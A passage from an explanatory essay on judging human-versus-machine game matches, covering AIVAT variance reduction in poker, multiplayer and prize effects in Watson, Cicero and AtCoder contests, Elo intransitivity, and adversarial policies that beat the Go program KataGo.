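| After the last shared card | 11 | +4 | Luck |
| End of the hand | 10 | −1 | Play |

The correction terms are now −8 and −4, so the player's credit is 10 − 8 − 4 = −2. A player of average skill would have won 12 with the same cards.

These corrections favour neither side because their expected value is zero. If half of all deals are worth 8 chips and the other half are worth −8, the corrections are −8 and +8, which average out over many hands. In general, if u is the estimated value after the event, the correction is E[u] − u, and its average is E[u] − E[u] = 0.

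A poor value function makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If the function wrongly values the good deals at 5 and the bad ones at −5, the corrections still average zero, but they leave 3 chips of luck in each result. AIVAT is safer in this respect than backgammon rollouts, which can be biased by a program's blind spots.

Poker programs add to the luck of the cards by choosing some of their actions at random, because a good player has to bluff unpredictably. Their developers can look up the probabilities, so AIVAT can correct for these choices as it does for cards. Suppose a program bluffs a quarter of the time in some situation and otherwise checks (makes no bet), and that bluffing is worth 6 chips and checking is worth 2. The expected value before the choice is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 chips. AIVAT subtracts 3 chips from the program's score when it bluffs and adds 1 when it checks,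 and these corrections average zero over the program's choices. It doesn't correct for the human's decisions because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

The last ingredient is the *base value*, which replaces the chips that actually changed hands. A human opponent cannot see the program's private cards, and so would have acted in the same way if the program had held different cards and made the same bets. AIVAT therefore works out the result for every hand the program could have held and takes an average, giving more weight to the hands with which the program was more likely to have bet as it did. If the program called a large bet and happened to hold one of the few hands that lose, the base value also takes account of the many hands that would have won. The full estimate is

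base value + the sum of all correction terms,

where the correction terms use the same averaging over possible hands.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of no-limit hold'em that a program played against itself. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, and the last column is calculated from this relationship.

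| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Value of one hand, in ordinary hands |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 | 1 |
| Correcting for cards only | 21.3 | 1.5 |
| Correcting for cards and averaging over private hands | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10.3 |

The 68% fall in the standard deviation means that a match needs less than a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Most of the saving depends on knowing the program's strategy, since correcting for the cards alone is only as useful as playing 50% more hands. The saving was still about tenfold in a second test, where the program faced a much stronger opponent.

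The method also worked on a match with humans. Late in 2016, 33 professional players from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, another no-limit program. Schmid reports that DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand by chips, with a 95% margin of error of 220. With AIVAT, the estimate was 486, with a margin of 40. The adjusted figure was close to the chip count and as precise as a chip count from about 30 times as many hands. It was also precise enough to judge individual players. Eleven players completed all 3,000 of their scheduled hands, and DeepStack was significantly ahead of ten of them.

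### Pluribus lost chips and won on the adjusted score

AIVAT did not change the winner of the DeepStack match, but it did for Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019. Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em in two formats: five professionals against one copy of the program, and one professional against five copies. The adjusted score favoured Pluribus in both formats.

Over 10,000 hands in the five-human format, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand in chips (standard error 88). After adjustment with AIVAT, the result was a win of 48 thousandths per hand (standard error 25). *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports both figures and concludes that the program was superhuman even though it finished behind in chips.

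The statistical adjustment turned Pluribus's loss into a win, which may look suspicious, but the loss was smaller than its standard error and so was weak evidence that Pluribus had played badly. The adjustment moved the score by 118 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The standard errors before and after the adjustment imply that the luck it removed would typically amount to about 84, so a shift of at least 118 in either direction would happen roughly 16% of the time.

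The adjusted lead is 1.92 standard errors, so whether it counts as statistically significant depends on the test. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test for whether the machine was better than the humans. If the sides were equal, the machine would gain a lead this large about 3% of the time. A two-sided test, which also allows for the machine being worse, gives 5.5%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

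If Ganzfried's figures come from a two-sided test, the humans led Claudico by between 1.64 and 1.96 standard errors. The evidence that humans were better than Claudico would then be about as strong as this format's evidence that Pluribus was better than humans, and a one-sided test would have given the humans a significant win in 2015. That would strengthen Polk's complaint about the shoe on the other foot. There is a reasonable defence of the one-sided test, since the researchers wanted to know whether Pluribus was superhuman, and a tie would have answered that question the same way as a loss. The other format also supported their conclusion. Still, a lead of just under two standard errors should not count as a tie for humans and a victory for a machine, unless the organisers chose the two tests for good reasons before play began.

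### Choosing the values after the match

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased holds for any value function, however bad, as long as the function stays the same whatever cards appear. Kim and Sandholm examined what happens if someone chooses the function after seeing the results.

In the earlier example, a player received cards worth 8 chips and won 10, for a credit of 2. An analyst who wanted the player to look weak could claim that the cards were worth 30, which would make the correction −30 and the credit −20. One who wanted the player to look strong could value them at −30, for a credit of 40. Either value would be harmless if the analyst fixed it before the deal, because the opposite error on bad cards would balance it over many hands. After the deal, the analyst knows which cards appeared and can choose values that push every correction in the same direction.

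Using the 10,000 Pluribus hands, Kim and Sandholm gave every situation that could affect the estimates its own value, and had a computer adjust those values to get the result they wanted. Their version of the method corrected only for luck in the cards, because they did not have the probabilities behind Pluribus's actions.

In the first experiment, the computer searched for values that made the adjusted results vary as little as possible. Less variation normally means more precision, but the resulting table showed all 14 players, including Pluribus, winning more than two big blinds per hand. Poker players consider a tenth of a big blind per hand an immense win rate, and in a zero-sum game the players can't all win.

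In the second experiment, the computer searched for value functions that would give statistically significant results. For each player, it found one that "proved" the player had won and another that "proved" the player had lost. Even the least extreme of these 28 results had a p-value (the probability of a result at least that large between equal players) below 10⁻⁶³. A significance test doesn't protect against this kind of search, because the test is valid only if nobody used the results to choose the method.

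Their remedy is to fix the value function before looking at the data, just as analysts should choose any method in advance. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say the Pluribus results were correct. Sandholm helped create Pluribus, so this is not an outside opinion, but there is good reason to believe it because the values usually come from a program's games against itself, which developers can run before any human plays.

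An outsider would have trouble confirming the Pluribus result. When Kim and Sandholm applied an established card-only correction to the hands, the program's estimated win rate was −98 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Their own card-only method gave −25. The standard errors were 85 and 99, so neither estimate contradicts or supports the published +48. Only the full version of AIVAT was precise enough to show a win, and it requires the program's action probabilities.

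Kim and Sandholm also tried to get more precision from the cards alone by giving less weight to hands whose values were uncertain. With their main value function, this reduced the number of hands needed by 43%. But the weights can reintroduce the bias that AIVAT avoids. With two simpler value functions, weighting raised Pluribus's estimated win rate from −80 to about zero, and the estimated bias was 80, enough to account for the entire increase.

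## What changes when one machine plays several humans at once?

In one of its two formats, Pluribus played five professionals who were also competing with each other. The humans in such a game don't form a single side, as they do in a chess match, and four things besides skill can affect the result. A lone machine has several rivals for first place, so it may usually lose even if it is the best player. Humans who know the same things take points from each other, which helps the machine. Players can team up against one opponent, or decide which of two others wins. And each human plays for a personal prize, which may not depend on beating the machine.

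### Why a lone machine often loses

If n equally strong players enter a contest, each finishes first with probability 1/n. A machine playing two equally strong humans will therefore lose two contests out of three on average. A newspaper can truthfully report each loss as a human beating the machine, even though each human also wins only a third of the time.

Stronger machines have the same handicap. In a simple model, a machine with odds of r to 1 against any one human finishes first against m such humans with probability

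r / (r + m).

A machine that wins 80% of its games against each human has odds of 4 to 1, so against two humans at once it finishes first 4/(4+1+1) = 67% of the time. The table gives the chance of first place for four machines.

| Machine's win rate against each human alone | 1 human | 2 humans | 6 humans | 12 humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 20% | 11% |
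| 80% | 80% | 67% | 40% | 25% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 76% | 61% |

A machine would have to beat each of twelve human opponents 92% of the time to have an even chance of finishing first. A fairer test is to compare its share of first places with 1/n, where n is the number of players. A machine that wins 40% of seven-player games loses most of them, but its six opponents win only 10% each on average.

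The 1/n baseline works only if every entrant has a real chance of winning, which is rarely true of a large open contest. Sakana AI reports that its ALE-Agent finished first in an online programming contest with 804 human participants. A baseline of one in 805 would be far too low, because most of those people were never likely to win. If only ten of them had a real chance, an entrant as good as those ten would win about one time in eleven. The same problem arises in forecasting tournaments with hundreds of entrants.

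### When two humans know the same answers

In a quiz where only the first player to press a buzzer can answer, two people with the same knowledge compete for the same clues. Suppose two humans and a machine each know the answers to 60% of the clues, and all players who know an answer are equally likely to buzz first. The machine's knowledge is unrelated to the humans', but the two humans' knowledge may overlap.

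When the machine knows an answer, it takes the clue for certain if neither human knows it, half the time if one does, and a third of the time if both do. Its share of all clues is

0.6 × (N + O/2 + B/3),

where N, O and B are the chances that neither human, one human or both humans know the answer. If the humans' knowledge has a correlation of c, then B = 0.36 + 0.24c.

| Correlation between the humans | Neither knows | One knows | Both know | Machine takes | Each human takes |
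|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 48% | 36% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| 0.2 | 20.8% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 32.2% | 29.8% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 36% | 24% |

All three players are equally good in every row. At full correlation, the machine still scores 50% more than either human, because the humans compete for the same clues and leave it all the clues they don't know. At a correlation of 0.2, it leads each human by only 2.4 clues per hundred.

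The advantage goes to the player whose answers differ most from the others', whether human or machine. One human playing two copies of the same program would gain in the same way. The advantage also depends on the rule that only one player can score on each clue. If everyone wrote down an answer to every question, all three would score 60% however correlated their answers were.

### Watson and the buzzer

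IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. In February 2011 it played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants, in a match decided by total winnings over two games. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

A *Jeopardy!* game has two rounds of 30 clues, each with a dollar value. When the host finishes reading a clue, the first player to buzz may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. Three of the clues are Daily Doubles, which only the player who picked them may answer, and that player chooses how much to stake. In Final Jeopardy, the last clue, all three players write down a stake before they see the clue.

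In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) describe a simulator they built partly from records of about 3,000 past episodes. They set the correlation between two humans at about 0.2, and between a human and Watson at zero, both for decisions to buzz and for whether answers were right. The humans were therefore taking clues away from each other, roughly as in the middle row of the table above.

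That cannot explain Watson's televised result. In the clue example, the two humans together always take more than the machine, even at full correlation, where they take 48% and it takes 36%. But Watson scored 69% more than Jennings and Rutter combined.

Buzzer speed is a much better candidate. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson would win about 80% of contested buzzes against two average contestants, 73% against two champions and 70% against two players of the highest class. If all three players were equally fast, each would win a third. Watson pressed a physical button, but it received an electronic signal when the buzzers went live. The humans had to watch for a light or anticipate the end of the host's sentence.

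Adding that speed to the clue example changes the outcome completely. If the machine wins 70% of buzzes when all three players know the answer, and 82% when only one human does (which follows if the two humans are equally fast), the shares become:

| Correlation between the humans | Speeds | Machine takes | Both humans together take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 31.2% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | Equal | 32.2% | 59.5% |
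| 0 | Machine faster | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| 0.2 | Machine faster | 48.6% | 43.1% |

Speed adds about 16 or 17 percentage points to the machine's share, while correlation adds at most one. A machine that knows no more than either human can now outscore both of them combined. Speed matters even more among experts, because they know most of the answers and so try to buzz on most clues. In the simulator, players as strong as Jennings and Rutter tried to buzz on 85.5% of clues. If the machine in the example tried as often, it would win the first buzz on 63% of clues, compared with 34% if it were only as fast as the humans.

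Watson's practice games are better evidence of its strength than the television match, which an equal player would have had a one-in-three chance of winning. Watson won 47 of 73 games against people chosen to resemble ordinary contestants, where an equal player would have won about 24. It then won 39 of 55 against people who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions, where an equal player would have won about 18. Both results are more than five standard errors above what an equal player would have achieved, so Watson was clearly stronger than its individual opponents under the conditions of the show.

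Watson's lead also looks smaller in the practice games. In the 55 games against champions, Watson's final score averaged $23,900 and the humans' averaged $12,400, so two such humans together would have had about $24,800, slightly more than Watson. The first televised game was unusual. Before its final clue, Watson had $36,681 and the two humans had $7,800 between them. At the same point in the second game, Watson had $23,440 and the humans had $23,800. Watson's scores in the practice games had a standard deviation of about $14,000, so one game as good as the first is not very surprising, but it accounts for most of the margin in a two-game match.

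Wagers explain less of Watson's success, since without the final clue of either televised game it would still have led the two humans' combined score by $60,121 to $31,600. In the practice games against champions, the final clue helped the humans. Watson had an unbeatable lead before that clue in 30 of the 55 games, and a human had one in only one game. Watson was ahead in 19 of the other 24 games before the final clue but won only nine of the 24.

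Daily Doubles favoured Watson, which found 53% of them in those games. Speed was again part of the reason, since the player who gave the last correct answer usually picks the next clue, and Watson picked half of the clues. Strong opponents responded by hunting for Daily Doubles themselves and staking nearly everything they had. This is sensible against a faster player, because large swings give the weaker player a better chance of finishing first, but it also makes the final scores a poorer guide to how much each player knew.

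### Playing for second place

The last clue of the televised match shows what happens when each human plays for a personal prize. First place was worth $1 million, second $300,000 and third $200,000. Before that clue, Watson had a two-game total of $59,174, Jennings $23,000 and Rutter $16,000.

Jennings could stake only his winnings from the second game, so his maximum total was $41,200. Watson staked $17,973, which would have left it with $41,201 after a wrong answer, a dollar more than Jennings's maximum. Jennings could no longer win, but he could still lose second place to Rutter, whose maximum was $21,600. He staked $1,000, so that even a wrong answer would leave him with $22,000. All three players then answered correctly.

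If Jennings had staked everything, the two humans would have finished with $62,800 between them instead of $45,600. His bet was right for him but lowered the human total by $17,200. Watson would have been ahead either way, but the gap between its final score and the humans' scores partly reflects how the prizes affected betting.

The prizes also changed how Watson played. In the practice games, its programmers had it maximise its chance of finishing first. For the television match, Tesauro and colleagues had it count second place as half a win.

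Human contestants protect second place even in ordinary episodes, where it paid only $1,000 more than third. The researchers modelled how contestants bet on the final clue when they were close behind the leader and had at least twice the third player's score. In the model, 27% of these bets are just small enough to stay ahead of the third player after a wrong answer, and only 15% are just large enough to overtake the leader. A bet of the first kind can also overtake the leader if the answer is right, so it doesn't always mean the player has given up on winning.

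### Ganging up, and Cicero's forty games

In many games, unlike quizzes, players can choose which opponent to take points from, and that choice may matter more than skill. Suppose two humans and an equally skilled machine each take one point per round from an opponent of their choice. If both humans always choose the machine, it finishes last, because it gains one point and loses two every round. If the humans always choose each other, the machine finishes first, because it gains one point every round and loses none.

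In Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them together. They compete for 34 territories called supply centres, and anyone who controls 18 wins outright. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that combined a language model with a planning system so that it could negotiate in English as well as move pieces. It played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league.

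Meta's paper in *Science* gives Cicero an average score of 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so a player as strong as the others would average one seventh, or 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. "More than double" sounds more impressive but adds no information, because every point Cicero gained also lowered the average of the other six.

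The league's scoring rule made each player's result depend on how the others divided the rest of the board. An outright winner took all the points. Otherwise each player's share was

(own centres)² / (sum of everyone's centres squared).

A player with ten centres scores 100/196 = 51% if the other six players have four each, but only 100/388 = 26% if two of them have twelve each and the rest have none.

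The rule can also let a losing player decide the game. Suppose three players remain, with 17, 15 and 2 centres. If the game stopped there, they would score 56%, 43% and 1%. If the smallest player lets the leader take one centre, the leader wins outright and scores 100%. If the second-placed player gets both of the smallest player's centres instead, the two large players tie at 50% each, so the smallest player can change the leader's score by 50 percentage points.

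Cicero's opponents did not know that one of the players was a program, so they could not unite against it for being one, which removed one possible bias against the machine. The 40 games are good evidence of how Cicero did against people who took it for another human, but they don't show how it would have done if its six opponents had known what it was and decided to eliminate it first.

Meta also ranked Cicero among the league's players. It was in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. Some cut-off is necessary, because a person who plays once and wins outright has an average of 100%. But even after five games a human's average is very noisy, while Cicero's was based on 40. This difference tends to make a strong machine's rank look worse than it should.

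Suppose, for example, that people's true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a machine is truly 10 points better than the average person, which puts it in the top 2%. If luck in a single game has a standard deviation of 20 points, it adds an error of about 9 points to a five-game average. The humans' observed averages are then twice as spread out as their true ones, and about 16% of the humans will appear better than the machine.

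A tournament within the league had the opposite problem. It let participants play up to six games and ranked them by the average of their best three, and Cicero came first of 21. This rule favours people who play more games, because they can drop their worst results. If luck follows a normal curve, playing six games instead of three is worth about 0.7 standard deviations. Only six of the participants played five or more games, so Cicero's first place is weaker evidence than its average over all 40 games.

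### Two teams of four

Organisers can avoid several of these problems by giving the humans a shared score. In 2021 Sony tested Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that races cars in the game *Gran Turismo*, in two team events. In each event, four Sophy cars raced four top human drivers three times. Drivers earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for finishing first to eighth, and the last race counted double.

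| Event | Humans | Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 86 | 70 |
| October 2021 | 52 | 104 |
| Two equal teams, on average | 78 | 78 |
| Largest possible win for Sophy | 40 | 116 |

Two teams of the same size each have an even chance of winning if their drivers are equally good. A human driver can also benefit the team by giving up a place to help a teammate, whereas Jennings had no reason to help Rutter.

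The July result is weak evidence of which team was better. If all eight drivers were equal and finished in random order, the gap would be at least July's 16 points nearly half the time. A gap of at least 52 points, as in October, would occur only about 1% of the time. That figure is somewhat too low, because four cars driven by one program are likely to do well or badly together on a given track, so luck can produce large gaps more often than it would with eight independent drivers. Even so, the October score is fairly strong evidence that Sophy was the better team that day.

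The results of the July and October events should not be added together, because Sony's researchers changed Sophy between them. They enlarged its neural network, adjusted its rewards and gave it a better mix of opponents to train against. Kasparov's two matches with Deep Blue should be kept separate for the same reason.

### One machine against the best of twelve

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual programming championship in Tokyo, has two divisions. The algorithm division uses problems with exact solutions, while the heuristic division asks contestants for the best solution they can find to an open-ended task. The 2025 heuristic final included a "Humans vs AI" match against a model from OpenAI, which also sponsored the event. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), the contest had one problem and lasted ten hours.

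The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, came first and the OpenAI model second. Dębiak wrote afterwards that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives his score as about 1.81 trillion points and the model's as about 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%.

Dębiak beat the machine, which finished ahead of every other human. AtCoder (2025) named twelve finalists, but the University of Warsaw (2025) counts eleven participants, and heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) likewise puts ten humans behind the machine. If the machine and all the finalists had been equally good, it would have come first only about 8% of the time, and first or second about 16% of the time, with either number of finalists. Its second place is therefore better evidence of its strength than the headline of a human victory suggests.

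Counting only the best human score also favours the humans through luck. If twelve people are equally skilled and their scores on a problem vary by chance, the top score will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above their usual level, while a single machine gets only one attempt. To find out whether the best human was better than the machine, organisers would need more problems, so that the same person had to keep winning.

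The 2026 finals left much less room for doubt. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won both divisions, even though the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to help humans. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026) lists twelve heuristic finalists, including eight of the previous year's twelve but not Dębiak. His absence probably did not change who won. He told Understanding AI that humans would need at least a few more days of work to match the machine's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

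The prizes still rewarded individuals. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen to a person who beat the machine and finished first, on top of the million yen for first place. Helping another human beat the machine would have earned nothing, and the rules barred contestants from publishing their solutions before the contest ended.

Cooperation would not have helped the humans enough to win the algorithm division. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five for 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. No human solved the third or fifth problem, so all twelve finalists pooling their correct solutions as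 a team would also have scored 4,300.

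## How far does the result depend on who played whom?

The AtCoder finalists all worked on the same problems, so their scores were directly comparable. In a match, a player's result depends on the opponent, and someone who beats a strong opponent may lose to a much weaker one. The verdict can therefore change with the pairings, even if no one plays better or worse.

### Ratings and cycles

*Intransitivity* means that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is a pure example. Most real games combine a general order of skill with some of these cycles, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023).

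Rating systems have no room for cycles, because they give each player a single number. In the Elo system, which chess made famous, the chance that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A player who is 191 points ahead should win 75% of the games, and one who is 382 points ahead should win 90%. The Bradley–Terry model is the same formula in another form. It gives each player a positive number s, and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B).

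After each game, the loser gives the winner points, and gives more if the result is an upset. If the largest possible transfer is 20 points, a player with a 75% chance of winning gains 5 for a win and loses 15 for a defeat. A player who does win 75% of the time gains as many points as they lose on average, so their rating stays roughly the same.

Now suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75% and C beats A in 75%. The table shows where the ratings settle under four schedules. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the average is set at zero.

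| Pairs that play each other | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | +191 | 0 | −191 |
| B–C and C–A | −191 | +191 | 0 |
| C–A and A–B | 0 | −191 | +191 |
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first schedule, A and C never meet. A ends up rated 382 points above C, so the formula gives A a 90% chance of beating C, although C would win three games out of four. Under the second schedule, A falls from first place to last without playing any worse. When all three pairs meet equally often, the ratings are equal and the formula wrongly predicts an even game for each pair.

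In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved that whenever no single set of ratings can reproduce all the win rates, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. They also proved that under any one fixed schedule that connects all the players, there is only one set of ratings at which the expected changes are zero. Ratings can therefore look stable and still depend on the schedule.

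The effect can be large even when the human players are evenly matched. The machine described earlier beats cautious players 80% of the time and aggressive players 40% of the time. If the humans all have the same rating, and keep it because they mostly play each other, the machine's rating would settle about 156 points above theirs against seven cautious players and two aggressive ones. Against two cautious players and seven aggressive ones, it would settle about 8 points below.

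Ratings can link separate groups only through games between them. If the only games between humans and machines were one person's games against one program, those results would determine the rating gap between all humans and all machines. A fixed reference point can help. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studied Hex on boards small enough for one program to play perfectly, and set that program's rating at zero. Nobody has a perfect player for full-sized Go or chess, and a reference point would not remove cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

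### AlphaStar changed between games

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Canaan and colleagues recount its first matches against professionals, in 2018 and 2019. It won ten games behind closed doors against two players, known as TLO and MaNa, and then lost a live game to MaNa.

The professionals faced a different agent (a separately trained version of the program) in each game, so they could not learn one opponent's habits over several games. Suppose each agent has its own flaw, which a professional discovers after two games against it. The professional wins 20% of games before discovering the flaw and 80% afterwards. In five games against one agent, the professional would win 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.8 on average. In five games against five different agents, the average would be 5 × 0.2 = 1. Changing agents between games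 could thus turn a narrow human victory into a 4–1 defeat, even though every agent is equally easy to beat once the professional knows its flaw.

Changing agents between games is defensible because DeepMind had trained a group of them, and a player who faces several tests the group better than one who faces the same agent repeatedly. But the 10–1 score then describes the group's performance, and only against two people. MaNa's live win doesn't show how much practice helped him, because DeepMind had also changed how the program saw the map.

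Later in 2019 DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on the game's public ladder, where an automatic system pairs players with similar ratings. AlphaStar now faced a large pool of opponents instead of two invited professionals, and the same versions of it played game after game. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league.

The ladder result is much better evidence of how AlphaStar performs against good players in general, but weaker evidence of how it would do against someone who had studied it, because players who don't know they are facing a program can't prepare for it. A ladder also chooses opponents by their current ratings, and Hamilton and colleagues point to earlier work showing that ratings may never settle under such a system when the game has cycles.

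### Ten wins in a row against OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played *Dota 2*, a video game for two teams of five. In 2018 it beat a team of semi-professionals and then lost to professionals at the year's biggest tournament. In April 2019 an improved version beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of thousands of competitive games, though one team beat it ten times in a row.

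Luck cannot explain those ten wins, so the team must have found a method that worked. If every team had a 0.6% chance in each game, the probability of winning ten in a row would be 0.006¹⁰, or about 6 in 100 sextillion. Canaan and colleagues cite a warning from the AI researcher Mike Cook that the program might fail in situations that had never come up while it trained against itself, such as unusual tactics or line-ups.

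The 99.4% figure is an average over the teams that happened to play. A program could reach it while beating ordinary teams 99.9% of the time and teams that know the method only 10% of the time, if very few of its games were against such informed teams.

| Share of games against teams that know the method | Program's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

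If the method became popular, the program's win rate would collapse without any change in the program.

The table mixes two kinds of strength. *Average-case strength* is the win rate against a given mix of opponents, and *worst-case strength* is the win rate against the most difficult one. Applying Hernández-Orallo's general definitions to opponents gives

average case = Σ qᵢwᵢ,  worst case = the smallest wᵢ,

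where qᵢ is the share of games against opponent i and wᵢ is the win rate against that opponent. The shares appear only in the average. Adding more weak opponents raises it, but leaves the worst case where it was.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock wins 80% of games in a pool where 80% of players choose scissors and the rest choose paper, but loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper. A player who picks among the three with equal probability averages 50% against any opponent, counting draws as half. The player who always plays rock has a better average than the random player in that pool, but a far lower score in the worst case.

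Average strength is also much easier to measure. Organisers can estimate it by sampling opponents, but to measure worst-case strength they would need to find the most difficult opponent, who may not have taken part. Before those ten defeats, the public results gave little sign that such a team was possible. The lowest observed win rate is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case strength.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

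The clearest evidence on worst-case strength comes from attacks on KataGo, a free Go program that is far stronger than any professional in ordinary play. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in *visits*. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move.

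In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could check how the copy would respond to any position, but had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's neural network.

The first adversary won on something close to a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

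Researchers trained a second adversary against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a more serious flaw. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chances of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

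The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move, which is well beyond human level. Even at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. The 95% interval for that figure is about 58% to 83%, so the adversary was probably still more likely to win than KataGo.

The adversary was still a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, describes how Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. This completes a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices and a novice beats the adversary. The adversary chose its moves as though its human opponent were KataGo, which probably made it play worse, but that specialisation is also why it beat KataGo.

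Elo ratings would represent this cycle badly. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a 623-point rating lead over KataGo, so an adversary that played only KataGo would be rated far above every professional. If it played only people like Tony Wang, it would be rated below them.

A human could also use the method. Kellin Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then, playing without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes Pelrine as an amateur, though his co-authors call him a Go expert.

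### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which eventually won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the retrained program, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

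Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which was to train much more on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo then trained against them. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was causing the flaw. The table gives attackers' win rates at the highest search setting reported for each program. The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues, and the December 2023 figure is from the project's page *Adversarial policies in Go*.

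| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, without the defences | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

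The rise from 17.5% to 56% doesn't mean KataGo got worse, because the researchers were also training new attackers. A win rate against a trained adversary depends on both the program and the effort put into training the attacker.

Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* gives a somewhat simpler picture, reporting that adversaries won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defences. The defending program used only 512 visits in the tests behind the first two figures, and 65,536 in the test behind the third. The attacker that won 81% won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, although a different attacker still won 42% at 65,536. Although the defences failed, they made KataGo harder to beat.

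The flaw persists partly because rings are rare. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack, estimates that large ones occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. If KataGo lost every such game, its average win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training to raise that average does little to fix the flaw. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer adds that ring positions come in an enormous number of varieties, that the program does not learn enough from ordinary fights to handle them, and that each adversary finds only one or two of the many weaknesses.

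In 2026 people were still describing the flaw as unfixed, though the evidence is thin. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news site, reports that Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat top programs by pretending to play like fools. He said the method worked even when the machine had a nine-stone head start. The post includes no game records, so it is better evidence of what a leading player believes than of current win rates. Machines are still stronger in ordinary play, and the world number one took a two-stone head start against KataGo that July, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

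### Is KataGo still superhuman?

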